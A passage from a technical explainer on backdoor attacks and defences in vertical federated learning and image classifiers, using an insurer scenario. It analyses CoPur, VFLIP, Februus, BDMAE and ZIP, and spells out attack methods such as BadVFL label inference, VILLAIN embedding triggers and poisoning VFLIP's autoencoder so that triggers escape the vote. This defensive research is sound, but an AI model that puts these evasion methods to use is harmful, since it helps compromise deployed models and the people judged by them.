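Leaving the distances in the sum unsquared limits the attacker's influence. Suppose a pharmacy joins the insurer's system, and in clean data all three suppliers always send the same number. The honest value is −2, but the wearable maker sends 4. Denoising by least squares gives the average of 4, −2 and −2, which is 0. If the wearable maker sends 40 instead, the result rises to 12. Minimising the sum of plain distances gives the median, −2, in both cases. With only the wearable maker and the clinic, however, every value between −2 and 4 has a total distance of 6, so the method doesn't give a unique answer.

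### What the certificate guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that CoPur recovers the clean embedding exactly, however large the corruption, under a condition on the clean data. Take any two different embeddings that the decoder can produce, and let $v$ be their difference. If at most $q$ participants are corrupt, the condition is that for every set $S$ of $q$ participants,

$$\sum_{i \notin S} \lVert v_i \rVert_2 > \sum_{i \in S} \lVert v_i \rVert_2.$$

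This condition is enough to give the true embedding the smallest total distance among clean embeddings. The true embedding matches every honest participant exactly, so switching to another clean embedding adds $\lVert v_i \rVert_2$ to the total for each honest participant. For each corrupt participant, the switch can reduce the total by at most $\lVert v_i \rVert_2$. The condition makes the overall increase larger than any possible reduction.

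When all participants send the same embedding, the condition holds as long as fewer than half are corrupt. It fails if two people differ only in their activity data, because all of $v$ then lies in the wearable maker's block. That company could send one person's activity embedding in place of the other's, and the result would be an ordinary clean embedding. *RIP*, which proposes another defence for this setting, similarly objects that malicious influence close to the manifold may remain. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because its assumption excludes the exact version of the problem. When the autoencoder is imperfect, the theorem guarantees only that the repaired embedding is within some distance $\Delta$ of the one a clean query would produce.

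The certificate is also hard to use in practice. The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* says that the number of corrupt participants the method can tolerate is hard to calculate except in extreme cases, such as identical embeddings, so an operator can't easily tell whether the guarantee covers their system. The theorem also concerns the best solution to the optimisation problem, while the implementation uses gradient descent, which can stop at a worse one. To guarantee the prediction as well as the embedding, the operator has to smooth the top model so that changes of size $\Delta$ don't alter its output, but the published results come from an unsmoothed model.

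### How well CoPur worked

Liu and colleagues tested CoPur on two datasets. For NUS-WIDE, they divided images and accompanying text among four participants, and the task was to choose one of five labels. For ExtraSensory, they divided phone and watch measurements among ten participants, and the task was to tell whether the user was sitting. In the targeted attack, one participant chooses its embedding to produce a particular wrong label. In the sign-flipping attack, the participant multiplies its honest embedding by −10, which requires no knowledge of the model.

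The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs that received their true label, which corresponds to the recovery rate for triggered inputs. "Denoising" passes the whole embedding through the same autoencoder that CoPur uses. "Random subsets" repeatedly keeps a few participants and sets the rest to zero, then takes a majority vote.

| Attack by one participant | No defence | Denoising | Random subsets | CoPur |
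|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE, targeted | 4.5 | 81.3 | 65.3 | 83.7 |
| NUS-WIDE, sign-flipping | 68.4 | 64.3 | 77.2 | 82.1 |
| ExtraSensory, targeted | 40.4 | 53.6 | 59.6 | 79.0 |
| ExtraSensory, sign-flipping | 69.6 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

CoPur came first in all four tests, but its lead over denoising varied widely. On NUS-WIDE, it led by only 2.4 percentage points against the targeted attack but by almost 18 against sign-flipping, where denoising did worse than no defence. Liu and colleagues designed the sign-flipping attack to correlate with the clean embeddings so that denoising would struggle to remove it, but they didn't design a comparable attack against CoPur. Their targeted attack uses the gradients of the top model but not those of the purification step, so an adaptive attack might do better.

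CoPur's accuracy drops when there is less redundancy among the participants. On NUS-WIDE, its accuracy under the targeted attack fell from 83.7% to 71.8% when a second participant sent nothing. On ExtraSensory, accuracy stayed high when three of the ten participants flipped their signs together, but dropped noticeably with four, which is still fewer than half. ExtraSensory is also a narrow test, because all the measurements came from one user and only 465 were for testing.

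Clean accuracy on ExtraSensory was 85.7% with CoPur and 83.5% without a defence. Liu and colleagues think the autoencoder probably helps by removing small amounts of noise. However, they also train a new top model on the autoencoder's outputs. An insurer using CoPur as described would have to retrain its top model first, although the weights would stay fixed when queries arrived. Each query takes a few seconds because the server solves a separate optimisation problem for it.

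### Does CoPur cover planted backdoors?

CoPur's threat model excludes planted backdoors because Liu and colleagues assume that nobody attacks the training process. This is plausible when the operator owns all the sensors, but they say that a malicious company in vertical federated learning would probably attack during training too. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, nevertheless list CoPur among backdoor purification methods, but they don't test it.

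The recovery theorem could still help against a backdoor if the autoencoder had learned from clean embeddings. The theorem makes no assumption about the top model, and restoring the honest activity embedding also removes the trigger. But the insurer's stored embeddings may already contain the trigger. Suppose the autoencoder is linear, so that the embeddings it can reproduce form a subspace. If this subspace contains both a low-risk person's embedding $l$ and the triggered version $l + t$, it also contains their difference $t$. Adding $t$ to a high-risk applicant's embedding then gives another point in the subspace, which CoPur would return unchanged. A non-linear autoencoder could learn that $t$ appears only with low-risk people, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

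*RVFR* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, does address planted backdoors, by changing how the system trains. The server first trains with each participant separately, so that a malicious one can't influence the others' bottom models. It then fits an autoencoder that can treat a small share of the training examples as corrupt. Finally, it purifies the stored embeddings much as CoPur does and trains the top model on the purified embeddings. At prediction time, it purifies queries in the same way.

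The guarantee for *RVFR* requires triggered training examples to be rare. In the linear case, their share $\beta$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \leq \frac{9}{121\,\mu k},$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the clean subspace and $\mu$ measures how much any direction in it depends on a few examples. The lowest possible $\mu$ is 1. Even then, a subspace of ten dimensions allows only 0.7% of the examples to carry the trigger. The method may tolerate more in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the wearable maker sends an embedding for every person in the training set, and nothing in the protocol stops it from adding the trigger to far more than 0.7% of them.

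## Triggers in one participant's embedding

VFLIP, which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2024, also learns from stored embeddings that may contain the trigger, but it doesn't need triggered examples to be rare. It relies on the attacker using the trigger on one class of people during training and on other classes afterwards.

The wearable maker has to follow this pattern because of the insurer's labels. Adding the trigger to people labelled high-risk would teach the top model the opposite of what the maker wants. Once the system is in use, the maker gains nothing by adding the trigger to low-risk applicants, because the insurer would approve them anyway. An autoencoder trained on the stored embeddings therefore has many examples of the trigger alongside healthy people's clinic embeddings and none alongside sick people's.

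This mismatch exists even if the triggered embedding looks ordinary on its own. Cho and colleagues designed VFLIP for attackers who plant a trigger, but some attacks, such as the one in *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026), use none.

### BadVFL and VILLAIN

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP against BadVFL, which puts the trigger in the attacker's local data, and VILLAIN, which adds it to the embedding.

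Xuan, Chen and colleagues introduced this version of BadVFL in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023). The attack in *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) is a different one with the same name.

Xuan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows one person in the target class. Suppose the wearable maker knows one low-risk customer. In each batch of training data, it substitutes that customer's activity data for the data of five other people, then looks at the gradients the insurer returns. The activity data are now identical, so any differences between the gradients come mainly from the clinic's data and the labels. If the top model is a single linear layer, $W_k$ contains its weights from the wearable maker's embedding to class $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that class, then the gradient for a person in class $c$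 is

$$g = \sum_k p_k W_k - W_c.$$

Early in training, the probabilities are similar for everyone, so the gradients differ mainly in $W_c$, and those of people in the same class point in similar directions. BadVFL assigns a person to the target class if the cosine similarity between their gradient and the known customer's is above 0.6. As the model improves, $p_c$ approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks towards zero. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found that gradients reveal labels only early in training.

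After finding enough low-risk people, the attacker replaces their local data with other people's and adds the trigger. On CIFAR-10, Xuan and colleagues gave each of two participants half of every photograph and used a small white square as the trigger. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded 95% of the time and clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, add the trigger after the bottom model has produced the embedding. According to Cho and colleagues' summary, the attacker selects the coordinates of its embedding that vary most between examples and adds the repeating pattern

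$$\gamma \cdot [\sigma, \sigma, -\sigma, -\sigma, \ldots],$$

where $\sigma$ is the average standard deviation of those coordinates and $\gamma$ sets the size of the trigger. While planting the backdoor, the attacker randomly deletes parts of the pattern and rescales it, which should make the model respond to imperfect copies as well. Beforehand, it trains its bottom model at a higher learning rate so that the top model comes to depend more on its embeddings.

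A larger $\gamma$ makes the attack stronger but easier to notice. In most of the VFLIP tests, $\gamma$ was 3 and the trigger covered 75% of the attacker's coordinates. If the embedding has $d$ coordinates, each measured in standard deviations, this trigger moves it by roughly $3\sqrt{0.75d} \approx 2.6\sqrt{d}$. Clean embeddings typically lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the average. A simple distance score computed on the wearable maker's embedding alone would probably catch a trigger this large, so comparing embeddings across participants matters more when the trigger is small.

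### Training the autoencoder

After joint training, the server standardises the embeddings from the last pass and trains the masked autoencoder on them in two alternating modes.

In the "N-1 to 1" mode, the server hides one randomly chosen participant's embedding and the autoencoder predicts it from all the others. Suppose again that a pharmacy has joined the wearable maker and the clinic. The autoencoder might predict the activity embedding from the clinic's and the pharmacy's embeddings. In the "1 to 1" mode, the server picks two participants and gives the autoencoder only one of their embeddings to predict the other. For example, it might predict the activity embedding from the clinic's alone. In both modes, only the error on the chosen hidden embedding counts towards the loss.

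The "N-1 to 1" mode prepares the autoencoder to replace one discarded embedding using all the others. The "1 to 1" mode prepares it for detection, where VFLIP predicts each embedding from one other embedding at a time. This stops the attacker from interfering with comparisons between honest participants. If VFLIP predicted the pharmacy's embedding from the clinic's and the wearable maker's together, a trigger in either one could spoil the prediction and make the pharmacy look suspicious.

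### Scores and votes

VFLIP compares each prediction error $s_{j \to i}$ with a threshold $t_i$, set $\rho$ standard deviations above the mean of all the errors for participant $i$ on the stored training embeddings. Cho and colleagues set $\rho$ to 2 on four datasets and 2.5 on a fifth. Each error above the threshold counts as a vote against participant $i$, and VFLIP flags the participant's embedding if there are more than $N/2$ votes, where $N$ is the number of participants.

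Suppose each of the three suppliers sends one number with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. A sick applicant's true values are all −2, but the wearable maker sends 4. The best prediction of one value from another is 0.9 times the other, which gives the following errors.

| Predicted from | Error on wearable maker's value | Error on clinic's value | Error on pharmacy's value |
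|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable maker (4) | – | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Clinic (−2) | 5.8 | – | 0.2 |
| Pharmacy (−2) | 5.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Votes against | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the errors on clean data are normally distributed, the threshold at $\rho = 2$ is about 0.87. The false value also produces votes against the clinic and the pharmacy, because neither matches the prediction made from it. But VFLIP flags a participant only if it receives more than 1.5 votes, so it flags only the wearable maker.

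If the wearable maker and the clinic were the only participants, each would get only one vote. VFLIP requires more than one vote to flag a participant, so it could never flag either of them. The assumption that attackers are a minority excludes this case, but Xuan and colleagues test mainly with two participants because, they say, most real systems have two. The insurer could avoid this problem if it had useful data of its own, such as past claims, because Cho and colleagues allow the server to take part with its own bottom model.

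The published rule is strict for larger groups as well.

| Participants | Votes needed | Maximum number of attackers | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

With the maximum number of attackers, the number of honest participants always equals the number of votes needed. VFLIP is therefore guaranteed to flag an attacker only if every honest participant's embedding produces a vote against it. Other attackers' embeddings are unlikely to produce a missing vote. If the attackers used their triggers together during training, the autoencoder has learned that the triggered embeddings belong together.

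To flag an attacker, all three honest participants must therefore agree in Cho and colleagues' four-participant tests, and all five must agree in their eight-participant tests with three attackers. If each honest participant's embedding produced the right vote 90% of the time, independently of the others, VFLIP would flag an attacker 73% of the time with three honest voters and 59% with five. Real votes are probably correlated, which would make unanimity more common. The strict rule does protect honest participants. In the four-participant tests, the attacker can cause one vote against the clinic, but VFLIP flags the clinic only if both other honest participants' embeddings also produce votes against it.

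Zhao and colleagues report that VFLIP detected triggers well on a vehicle dataset with only two participants. The published rule can't do this, so their implementation may count votes differently.

### The least informative participant

Requiring unanimity gives a veto to the honest participant whose data are least useful for predicting the attacker's. Suppose the clinic's value has a correlation of 0.9 with activity, but the pharmacy's has only 0.3. The usual errors in predicting activity then have standard deviations of 0.44 for the clinic and 0.95 for the pharmacy. VFLIP pools both sets of errors to compute the wearable maker's threshold, which comes to about 1.54.

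If the trigger adds 2 to the activity value, the clinic's prediction error exceeds 1.54 about 85% of the time and the pharmacy's about 69%. VFLIP needs both votes, so it catches at most 69% of triggered queries. If the clinic's predictions had a separate threshold, set by the same formula, the clinic's vote alone would catch more than 99%.

A separate threshold for each pair would help here, because an error of 1.5 is unusual for the clinic's predictions but common for the pharmacy's. It wouldn't remove the pharmacy's veto, because VFLIP would still need the pharmacy's vote even if the pharmacy's records contained no information about activity.

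### Every query is rebuilt

After removing the flagged embeddings, VFLIP rebuilds the full set, so it replaces the honest participants' embeddings as well as the attacker's.

It does the same when it flags nobody. The autoencoder then receives every embedding, and the top model receives the autoencoder's versions of them. In effect, the vote determines only which embeddings the autoencoder can use.

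This gives the insurer some protection against triggers that escape the vote, but it puts every legitimate applicant at risk of a repair error. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 queries, repairing only the flagged ones exposed about 10,000 legitimate users to that risk, while VFLIP would expose all 999,900. If clean accuracy fell by two percentage points, the service would give about 20,000 more wrong answers, even though only 100 queries carried a trigger.

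The autoencoder is also never trained for the task it performs on every unflagged query, which is to take a complete set of embeddings and reproduce them. Both training modes hide the embedding it has to predict.

In the two-supplier case, the wearable maker sends 4, the clinic sends −2, and VFLIP can't flag either. If the autoencoder predicts each value from the other, as it did in training, it outputs −1.8 for activity and 3.6 for the clinic. This removes the trigger from the activity value but makes a sick applicant's medical record look extremely healthy. A real autoencoder might handle a complete set of values better, but it isn't specifically trained to.

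The same gap appears after VFLIP removes three of the eight embeddings, leaving five. The autoencoder was trained with seven visible embeddings and with one, but not with five.

### Results in the original tests

In 2024, Cho and colleagues reported that VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. Zhao and colleagues contested these results in their 2026 benchmark.

Cho and colleagues used five datasets: CIFAR-10 and the five-class version of NUS-WIDE from the CoPur tests; CINIC-10 and Imagenette, which, like CIFAR-10, contain photographs in ten classes; and Bank Marketing, which describes a bank's customers and has two classes. In the main tests, they divided each example among four participants, one of them an attacker. They ran BadVFL and VILLAIN once with an attacker who knew the training labels and had a poisoning budget of 50%, and once with an attacker who had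 to infer the labels and had a budget of 10%. These are probably percentages of the target class, because other tests used budgets of up to 90% and each CIFAR-10 class makes up only 10% of the data.

Another set of tests used eight participants, three of them attackers who knew the labels and worked together. The table shows results averaged over the attacks, first without VFLIP and then with it.

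| Dataset | Clean accuracy, 4 participants | Attack success, 4 participants | Clean accuracy, 8 participants | Attack success, 8 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6% → 74.9% | 78.7% → 6.4% | 73.1% → 69.5% | 99.7% → 6.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 63.8% → 62.2% | 74.1% → 6.2% | 60.2% → 57.3% | 99.9% → 3.8% |
| Imagenette | 74.0% → 71.5% | 86.8% → 5.7% | 70.7% → 66.8% | 99.2% → 3.0% |
| NUS-WIDE | 83.1% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 8.9% | 82.3% → 79.6% | 99.9% → 11.0% |
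| Bank Marketing | 93.8% → 91.0% | 66.3% → 9.5% | 93.6% → 90.6% | 100.0% → 17.4% |

The published four-participant results average 79.3% without VFLIP and 7.3% with it, slightly different from the headline figures. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points with four participants and by 2.6 to 3.9 points with eight. Cho and colleagues report larger losses, 2.2% to 3.4% and 3.1% to 5.5% respectively, because they express them as percentages of the original accuracy.

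Some of the remaining "successful" attacks are probably ordinary mistakes. If a ten-class model is 74% accurate and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns the target class to about 3% of inputs from other classes without any attack. With VFLIP running, VILLAIN succeeded 2.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the labels, so the trigger no longer seemed to give the attacker any advantage. Cho and colleagues didn't measure the recovery rate, so it's unclear how often the model gave the right answers. The 9.5% attack success rate on Bank Marketing is also close to what a 91% accurate two-class model might produce by mistake, but the 17.4% in the eight-participant test is too high to explain this way.

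VFLIP was less effective against BadVFL when the attacker had to infer the labels. On CIFAR-10, this attacker succeeded 14.0% of the time against VFLIP, compared with 5.5% for one who knew the labels. Without a defence, the attacker who knew the labels did better, succeeding 97.5% of the time compared with 30.6%. The same reversal occurred on the other two photograph datasets. One possible reason is that label inference was only about 89% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the attacker would have put some triggers on images outside the target class, and the autoencoder would have learned those combinations as normal. But VILLAIN used the same label inference and succeeded only 3.2% of the time, so this can't be the whole explanation.

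The competing defences did much worse. They included two ways of pruning the model, adding noise to the embeddings, and DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise to the updates. Against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, when the attacker knew the labels, pruning and noisy embeddings left the attack success rate above 99%, and DP-SGD reduced it only to 64%. When the attacker had to infer the labels, DP-SGD reduced it to 20%. But all these methods came from other settings, and Cho and colleagues didn't compare VFLIP with CoPur.

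The photograph datasets probably also favour VFLIP, because parts of the same photograph are likely to be more redundant than activity data and medical records.

### Small triggers and the two training modes

VILLAIN's attacker can try to escape detection by using a smaller trigger. Cho and colleagues varied the trigger's magnitude, $\gamma$, from 0.1 to 4.5 and found that VFLIP kept the attack success rate low even when $\gamma$ was below 2. They attribute this to the autoencoder, which reconstructs the attacker's embedding even if the vote does not detect the trigger.

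This is plausible, because during training the autoencoder predicted each embedding entirely from the other participants' embeddings. Its reconstruction of the wearable maker's embedding should therefore depend mostly on the clinic's and the pharmacy's. But the vote must also contribute, because Cho and colleagues found that changing $\rho$ traded robustness against accuracy, and $\rho$ affects only the vote.

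On Imagenette, autoencoders trained using only the "1 to 1" mode gave a clean accuracy of 71% to 73%, about the same as those trained using both modes. Training with only the "N-1 to 1" mode reduced clean accuracy to between 25% and 41%. So an unsuitable autoencoder can make the model much less accurate on clean queries, even though the top model hasn't changed.

Cho and colleagues don't explain the collapse. The "N-1 to 1" mode has a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the other mode's, so the autoencoder may not have finished learning. The combined training had one clear benefit on Imagenette. When the BadVFL attacker knew the labels, attack success was 1.3% with both modes and 10.8% with "1 to 1" alone.

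On one two-class dataset, "N-1 to 1" alone gave 50% accuracy. This dataset is listed as NUS-WIDE in the published table, but the accuracies match Bank Marketing, so the dataset names are probably swapped. Attack success was 0% in one test and 100% in two others, as expected if the model predicted the same class for every customer.

### Poisoning the autoencoder

An attacker who knows about VFLIP can try to corrupt the embeddings the autoencoder learns from. In Cho and colleagues' adaptive attack, the wearable maker would plant the backdoor as usual, then add the trigger to the embeddings of some medium- and high-risk people during the last pass over the training data. The server stores the embeddings from this pass, so the autoencoder learns that the trigger can appear beside any kind of clinic record. The attacker chooses the probability $\eta$ of adding the trigger to the embedding of a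 person outside the target class.

This should weaken detection in two ways. The autoencoder may start to predict the trigger for high-risk people. Even if it doesn't, the poisoned examples raise the attacker's threshold $t_i$, because VFLIP computes it from the attacker's scores on the same stored data.

To see how much, suppose the autoencoder keeps predicting clean embeddings for everyone. A share $q$ of the wearable maker's stored embeddings carry the trigger and get a high score $b$, while the rest get a low score $a$. The threshold is then

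$$t = a + (b-a)\left(q + \rho\sqrt{q(1-q)}\right).$$

A triggered query also scores about $b$, so VFLIP misses it if $t \geq b$, which happens when

$$q \geq \frac{1}{1+\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 2$, this share is 20%, so an attacker who put the trigger on a fifth of the people in the last pass could escape every vote, however large the trigger was. Real scores vary more, so the exact share would differ.

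The insurer is still training the top model during the last pass, so the model learns from each triggered high-risk person that the trigger can mean "high risk", which works against the backdoor. Cho and colleagues found that attack success with VFLIP rose only slightly as $\eta$ increased, while attack success without a defence fell sharply. They conclude that the attacker can't corrupt the autoencoder without giving up much of the attack's power. The reconstruction may also have helped by weakening triggers that got past the vote.

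This protection depends on when the server collects the embeddings. If the insurer asked for another set of embeddings after training the top model, and used them to train the autoencoder, the wearable maker could add the trigger to anyone's embedding without weakening the backdoor. An insurer that wanted cleaner reference data could easily make this mistake.

Cho and colleagues' test also doesn't rule out other adaptive attacks. For example, an attacker could design a trigger that keeps just one honest participant's prediction error below the threshold. Under the strict voting rule, that could be enough to avoid a flag, though the trigger would still have to survive the reconstruction.

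### Comparing predicted classes instead

Two later defences look at what the embeddings imply about the class. VFLMonitor (2025) addresses hijacking, in which one participant steers the joint model's predictions. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a participant with only 10% of the features could do this nearly 90% of the time on a two-class task.

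According to Zhao and colleagues, VFLMonitor uses the $k$ most likely classes for each participant and needs clean reference embeddings. Presumably, it treats a participant as suspect when its likely classes don't match the others'. This could catch the wearable maker if its embedding pointed to "low risk" while the clinic's and the pharmacy's pointed to "high risk". Comparing classes also avoids predicting every detail of an embedding, since most of those details may not affect the risk.

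However, $k$ is difficult to choose. If the test is whether two participants' lists share a class, $k = 1$ raises an alarm whenever honest participants favour different classes. In the insurer's three-class task, $k = 2$ never raises an alarm, because any two lists of two classes must overlap. Zhao and colleagues found that $k$ strongly affected both detection and false alarms and needed tuning for each dataset. Defenders can't tune $k$ properly without examples of the attack.

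Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*, use the model's response to a query to estimate how likely the query is to carry a trigger. Their detector combines two measures, Class Activation Probability and Class Activation Contribution. These use the association between triggered inputs and the target label, and differences between the model's responses to clean and triggered inputs. Yuan and colleagues report high detection accuracy on tabular and image data.

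A backdoor only works if it pushes the model towards the target class, so an attacker can't avoid this evidence as easily as a mismatch between embeddings. Looking for it might also work with two participants, where VFLIP's vote can't. But a genuinely low-risk applicant also produces a strong response for "low risk", so the detector has to distinguish a trigger from good evidence. The detector only finds triggers, so the insurer would still need another way to decide on the applications it flags.

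## Triggers in image pixels

The insurer receives only embeddings, but a car that reads traffic signs has the whole image and can repair the pixels before classifying it. The right repair depends on how much of the image the trigger covers. A Post-it note on a stop sign completely hides a small area, while a faint pattern across the whole image changes every pixel slightly.

One formula describes both. If $x$ is the clean image, $t$ the trigger pattern and $b$ a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel, the triggered image is

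$$x' = (1-b) \odot x + b \odot t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For the Post-it note, $b$ is 1 on the note and 0 elsewhere. A defender who finds the note can leave the rest of the image alone, but has to invent what was behind it. For the faint pattern, $b$ is a small number such as 0.1 everywhere. There is then nothing to cut out and no untouched area to preserve, so the repair has to change the whole image. Warping attacks such as WaNet, which shift the pixels slightly, don't fit the formula but pose the same problem.

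### Februus: cutting out the most influential region

A patch that overrides everything else in an image should be the region with the most influence on the prediction. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, used this to find triggers with GradCAM, an existing tool for explaining a network's predictions. GradCAM works with feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional layer computes across an image. If $y^c$ is the model's score for the predicted class and $a_i^{kl}$ is the activation of map $i$ at position $(k,l)$, each map gets the weight

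$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k,l} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_i^{kl}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions. A map has a large weight if raising its activations would raise the score. The weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero, is a heat map of the regions that support the prediction. Februus covers the hottest region with a neutral colour. To decide how much to cover, the defender uses labelled test images and removes as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy below 2%.

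Leaving the hole blank can reduce accuracy by up to 10%, so a generative adversarial network fills it in. One part of this network generates the missing region. Two others are trained to distinguish the result from a real photograph, one using the whole image and the other only the generated region. Training needs clean photographs but no labels.

Without Februus, every attack in the main tests succeeded 100% of the time. These are the percentages from the 2019 paper.

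| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy with Februus | Triggered images correct | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 0.25 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 96.8 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 0.00 |
| Belgian traffic signs | 97.0 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 0.12 |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.00 |

With Februus, the model did slightly better on triggered images than on clean ones in both traffic-sign datasets. A likely reason is that Februus removes the hottest region of the image. On a triggered sign that region is the Post-it note, but on a clean sign it is the sign itself, which the model needs for its prediction.

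This side effect was much larger when Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested Februus on a deeper face-recognition network in *Mask and Restore*. Clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 65.5%, while the model still recognised 89.5% of triggered faces. They replaced GradCAM with newer versions because it didn't suit their networks, so they weren't testing the original system. But they also chose the best threshold for each attack after seeing the results, which should have helped Februus.

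Februus is weaker when the trigger doesn't dominate the model's prediction. Doan and colleagues built a face-recognition backdoor that was meant to work for only 50 of 170 people, so the model had to take the face into account as well as the trigger. Februus reduced this attack's success rate from 98% to 15%, whereas it reduced the ordinary trigger's to zero. Februus also needs the model's gradients, which a customer of a hosted model can't get.

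### Mask and Restore: searching with a masked autoencoder

Sun and colleagues designed their defence, BDMAE, for that customer. It needs only the predicted label, not probabilities or clean examples from the task. It restores images with a publicly available masked autoencoder that works on a 14 × 14 grid of patches.

BDMAE begins by hiding a random 75% of the image's patches, reconstructing them and classifying the result with the model. It does this 25 times, in five rounds of five, then gives each patch two scores for how likely it is to contain a trigger.

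The image score measures how poorly the restoration matches the query image. In each round, BDMAE combines the restored patches from the five restorations and compares the result with the query using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce a Post-it note from the rest of the sign, so similarity is low there. The score is 1 minus the similarity, averaged over the five rounds.

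A patch's label score is the share of the 25 masks that both hid the patch and changed the prediction. If the trigger fits inside one patch and the model returns to the true label whenever a mask hides it, the trigger patch has an expected score of 0.75. A harmless patch still scores about 0.56, because each mask that hides the trigger also hides about three-quarters of the other patches. If the trigger covers a block of nine patches and any one of them is enough to activate the backdoor, a mask hides the whole trigger only about 7% of the time. The label score then provides very little information, so the image score becomes more important.

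For small triggers, by contrast, the label score works better than the image score. On face photographs with icons of 15 × 15 pixels, the image score alone left attack success between 5% and 44%, depending on the icon, while the label score alone left it between 0.1% and 7.5%.

### Refining the scores and rebuilding the image

Because a gap like 0.75 against 0.56 is small and 25 masks give noisy estimates, BDMAE runs ten further tests for each score. Each test hides half of the highest-scoring patches. The selection starts from the top patch and favours high scores and neighbours of patches already chosen, since triggers are usually continuous shapes. If hiding this half changes the label, its patches gain 0.05 each and those in the other half lose 0.05. If the label stays the same, the adjustments are reversed. Ten tests can move a score by up to 0.5 in either direction.

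On a clean image, the label should rarely change, so the patches that looked most suspicious keep losing points.

BDMAE then averages the two scores and applies five thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6. If more than a quarter of the image exceeds the lowest threshold, it raises all five. For each threshold, it hides and restores the patches that score above it. It then averages the restored versions of each patch and keeps the original pixels everywhere else. The model's prediction on this rebuilt image is the final label, and the earlier predictions only help to locate the trigger. With the published settings, the model makes 47 predictions for each image: one for the query, 25 for the random masks, 20 during refinement and one for the rebuilt image.

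The 2023 results below are averages over several patch triggers and use the larger of two autoencoders. The last three datasets are subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy with BDMAE | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 170 | 95.5% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
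| ImageNet10 | 10 | 89.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet50 | 50 | 84.0% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet100 | 100 | 82.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

Attack success fell from 100% to 2.2% on faces and from 89.2% to 3.9% on ImageNet10. On a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, it fell from 99% to 0.7%.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet100 dropped by almost 13 percentage points, and models without any backdoor lost about as much. As with Februus, accuracy was sometimes higher on triggered images than on clean ones. With 100 classes, hiding most of a clean photograph probably changes the label often, which gives ordinary content a high label score. On a triggered photograph, the label stays fixed until a mask hides the trigger, so the score correctly locates the trigger. Better restoration helps, since clean accuracy on ImageNet100 was only 59% with the smaller autoencoder.

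BDMAE also worked less well against less conventional patches. When each image had its own trigger of coloured curves or shapes, attacks still succeeded 10% to 13% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 21% to 27% on traffic signs. Faint triggers are hard to find, but simple changes to the image can disrupt them. Against a faint patch of noise on ImageNet10, BDMAE recovered at most 73% of triggered images, while shrinking the image and padding it back to size recovered 83%.

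### ZIP: degrading and restoring the whole image

Zero-shot image purification (ZIP), from 2023, blurs the whole image and removes its colour, without first locating the trigger. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then restores the image. "Zero-shot" means that the defender doesn't train this model on images from the task.

Blurring and removing colour are linear transformations, so their effect on a trigger is easy to work out. If $A$ is the transformation and $\delta$ is the change that the trigger makes to the image, then

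$$A(x+\delta) = Ax + A\delta.$$

The trigger disappears completely if $A\delta = 0$. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 120, and the blur replaces both with their average, 110. A trigger that adds 10 to one and subtracts 10 from the other leaves the average at 110, so the blur removes it. A trigger that adds 10 to both raises the average to 120 and survives. But a clean image with values of 120 and 100 also has an average of 110, so the blurred pixels don't determine which image to restore, and the diffusion model fills in whatever looks most natural.

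ZIP should therefore remove fine noise better than smooth patterns, but also damage real details of the same size as the noise. A stronger blur removes more of the noise and more of the detail. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), which uses ZIP as a baseline, chose ZIP's settings by trial to balance removing the trigger against preserving the content. According to *BDFirewall*, a simple transformation of the whole image fails against large patterns and irreversibly damages clean features. *BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP on a model that describes images and found that patch triggers can also survive.

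### What happens when the assumption is wrong

In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested these repairs and SampDetox against both kinds of trigger. SampDetox adds light noise everywhere and stronger noise where a visible trigger seems likely, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The researchers' own method, SemPurify, first uses a separate image-tagging model to describe the image with an embedding and words such as "church" and "tower". It then blurs the image and restores it using that description.

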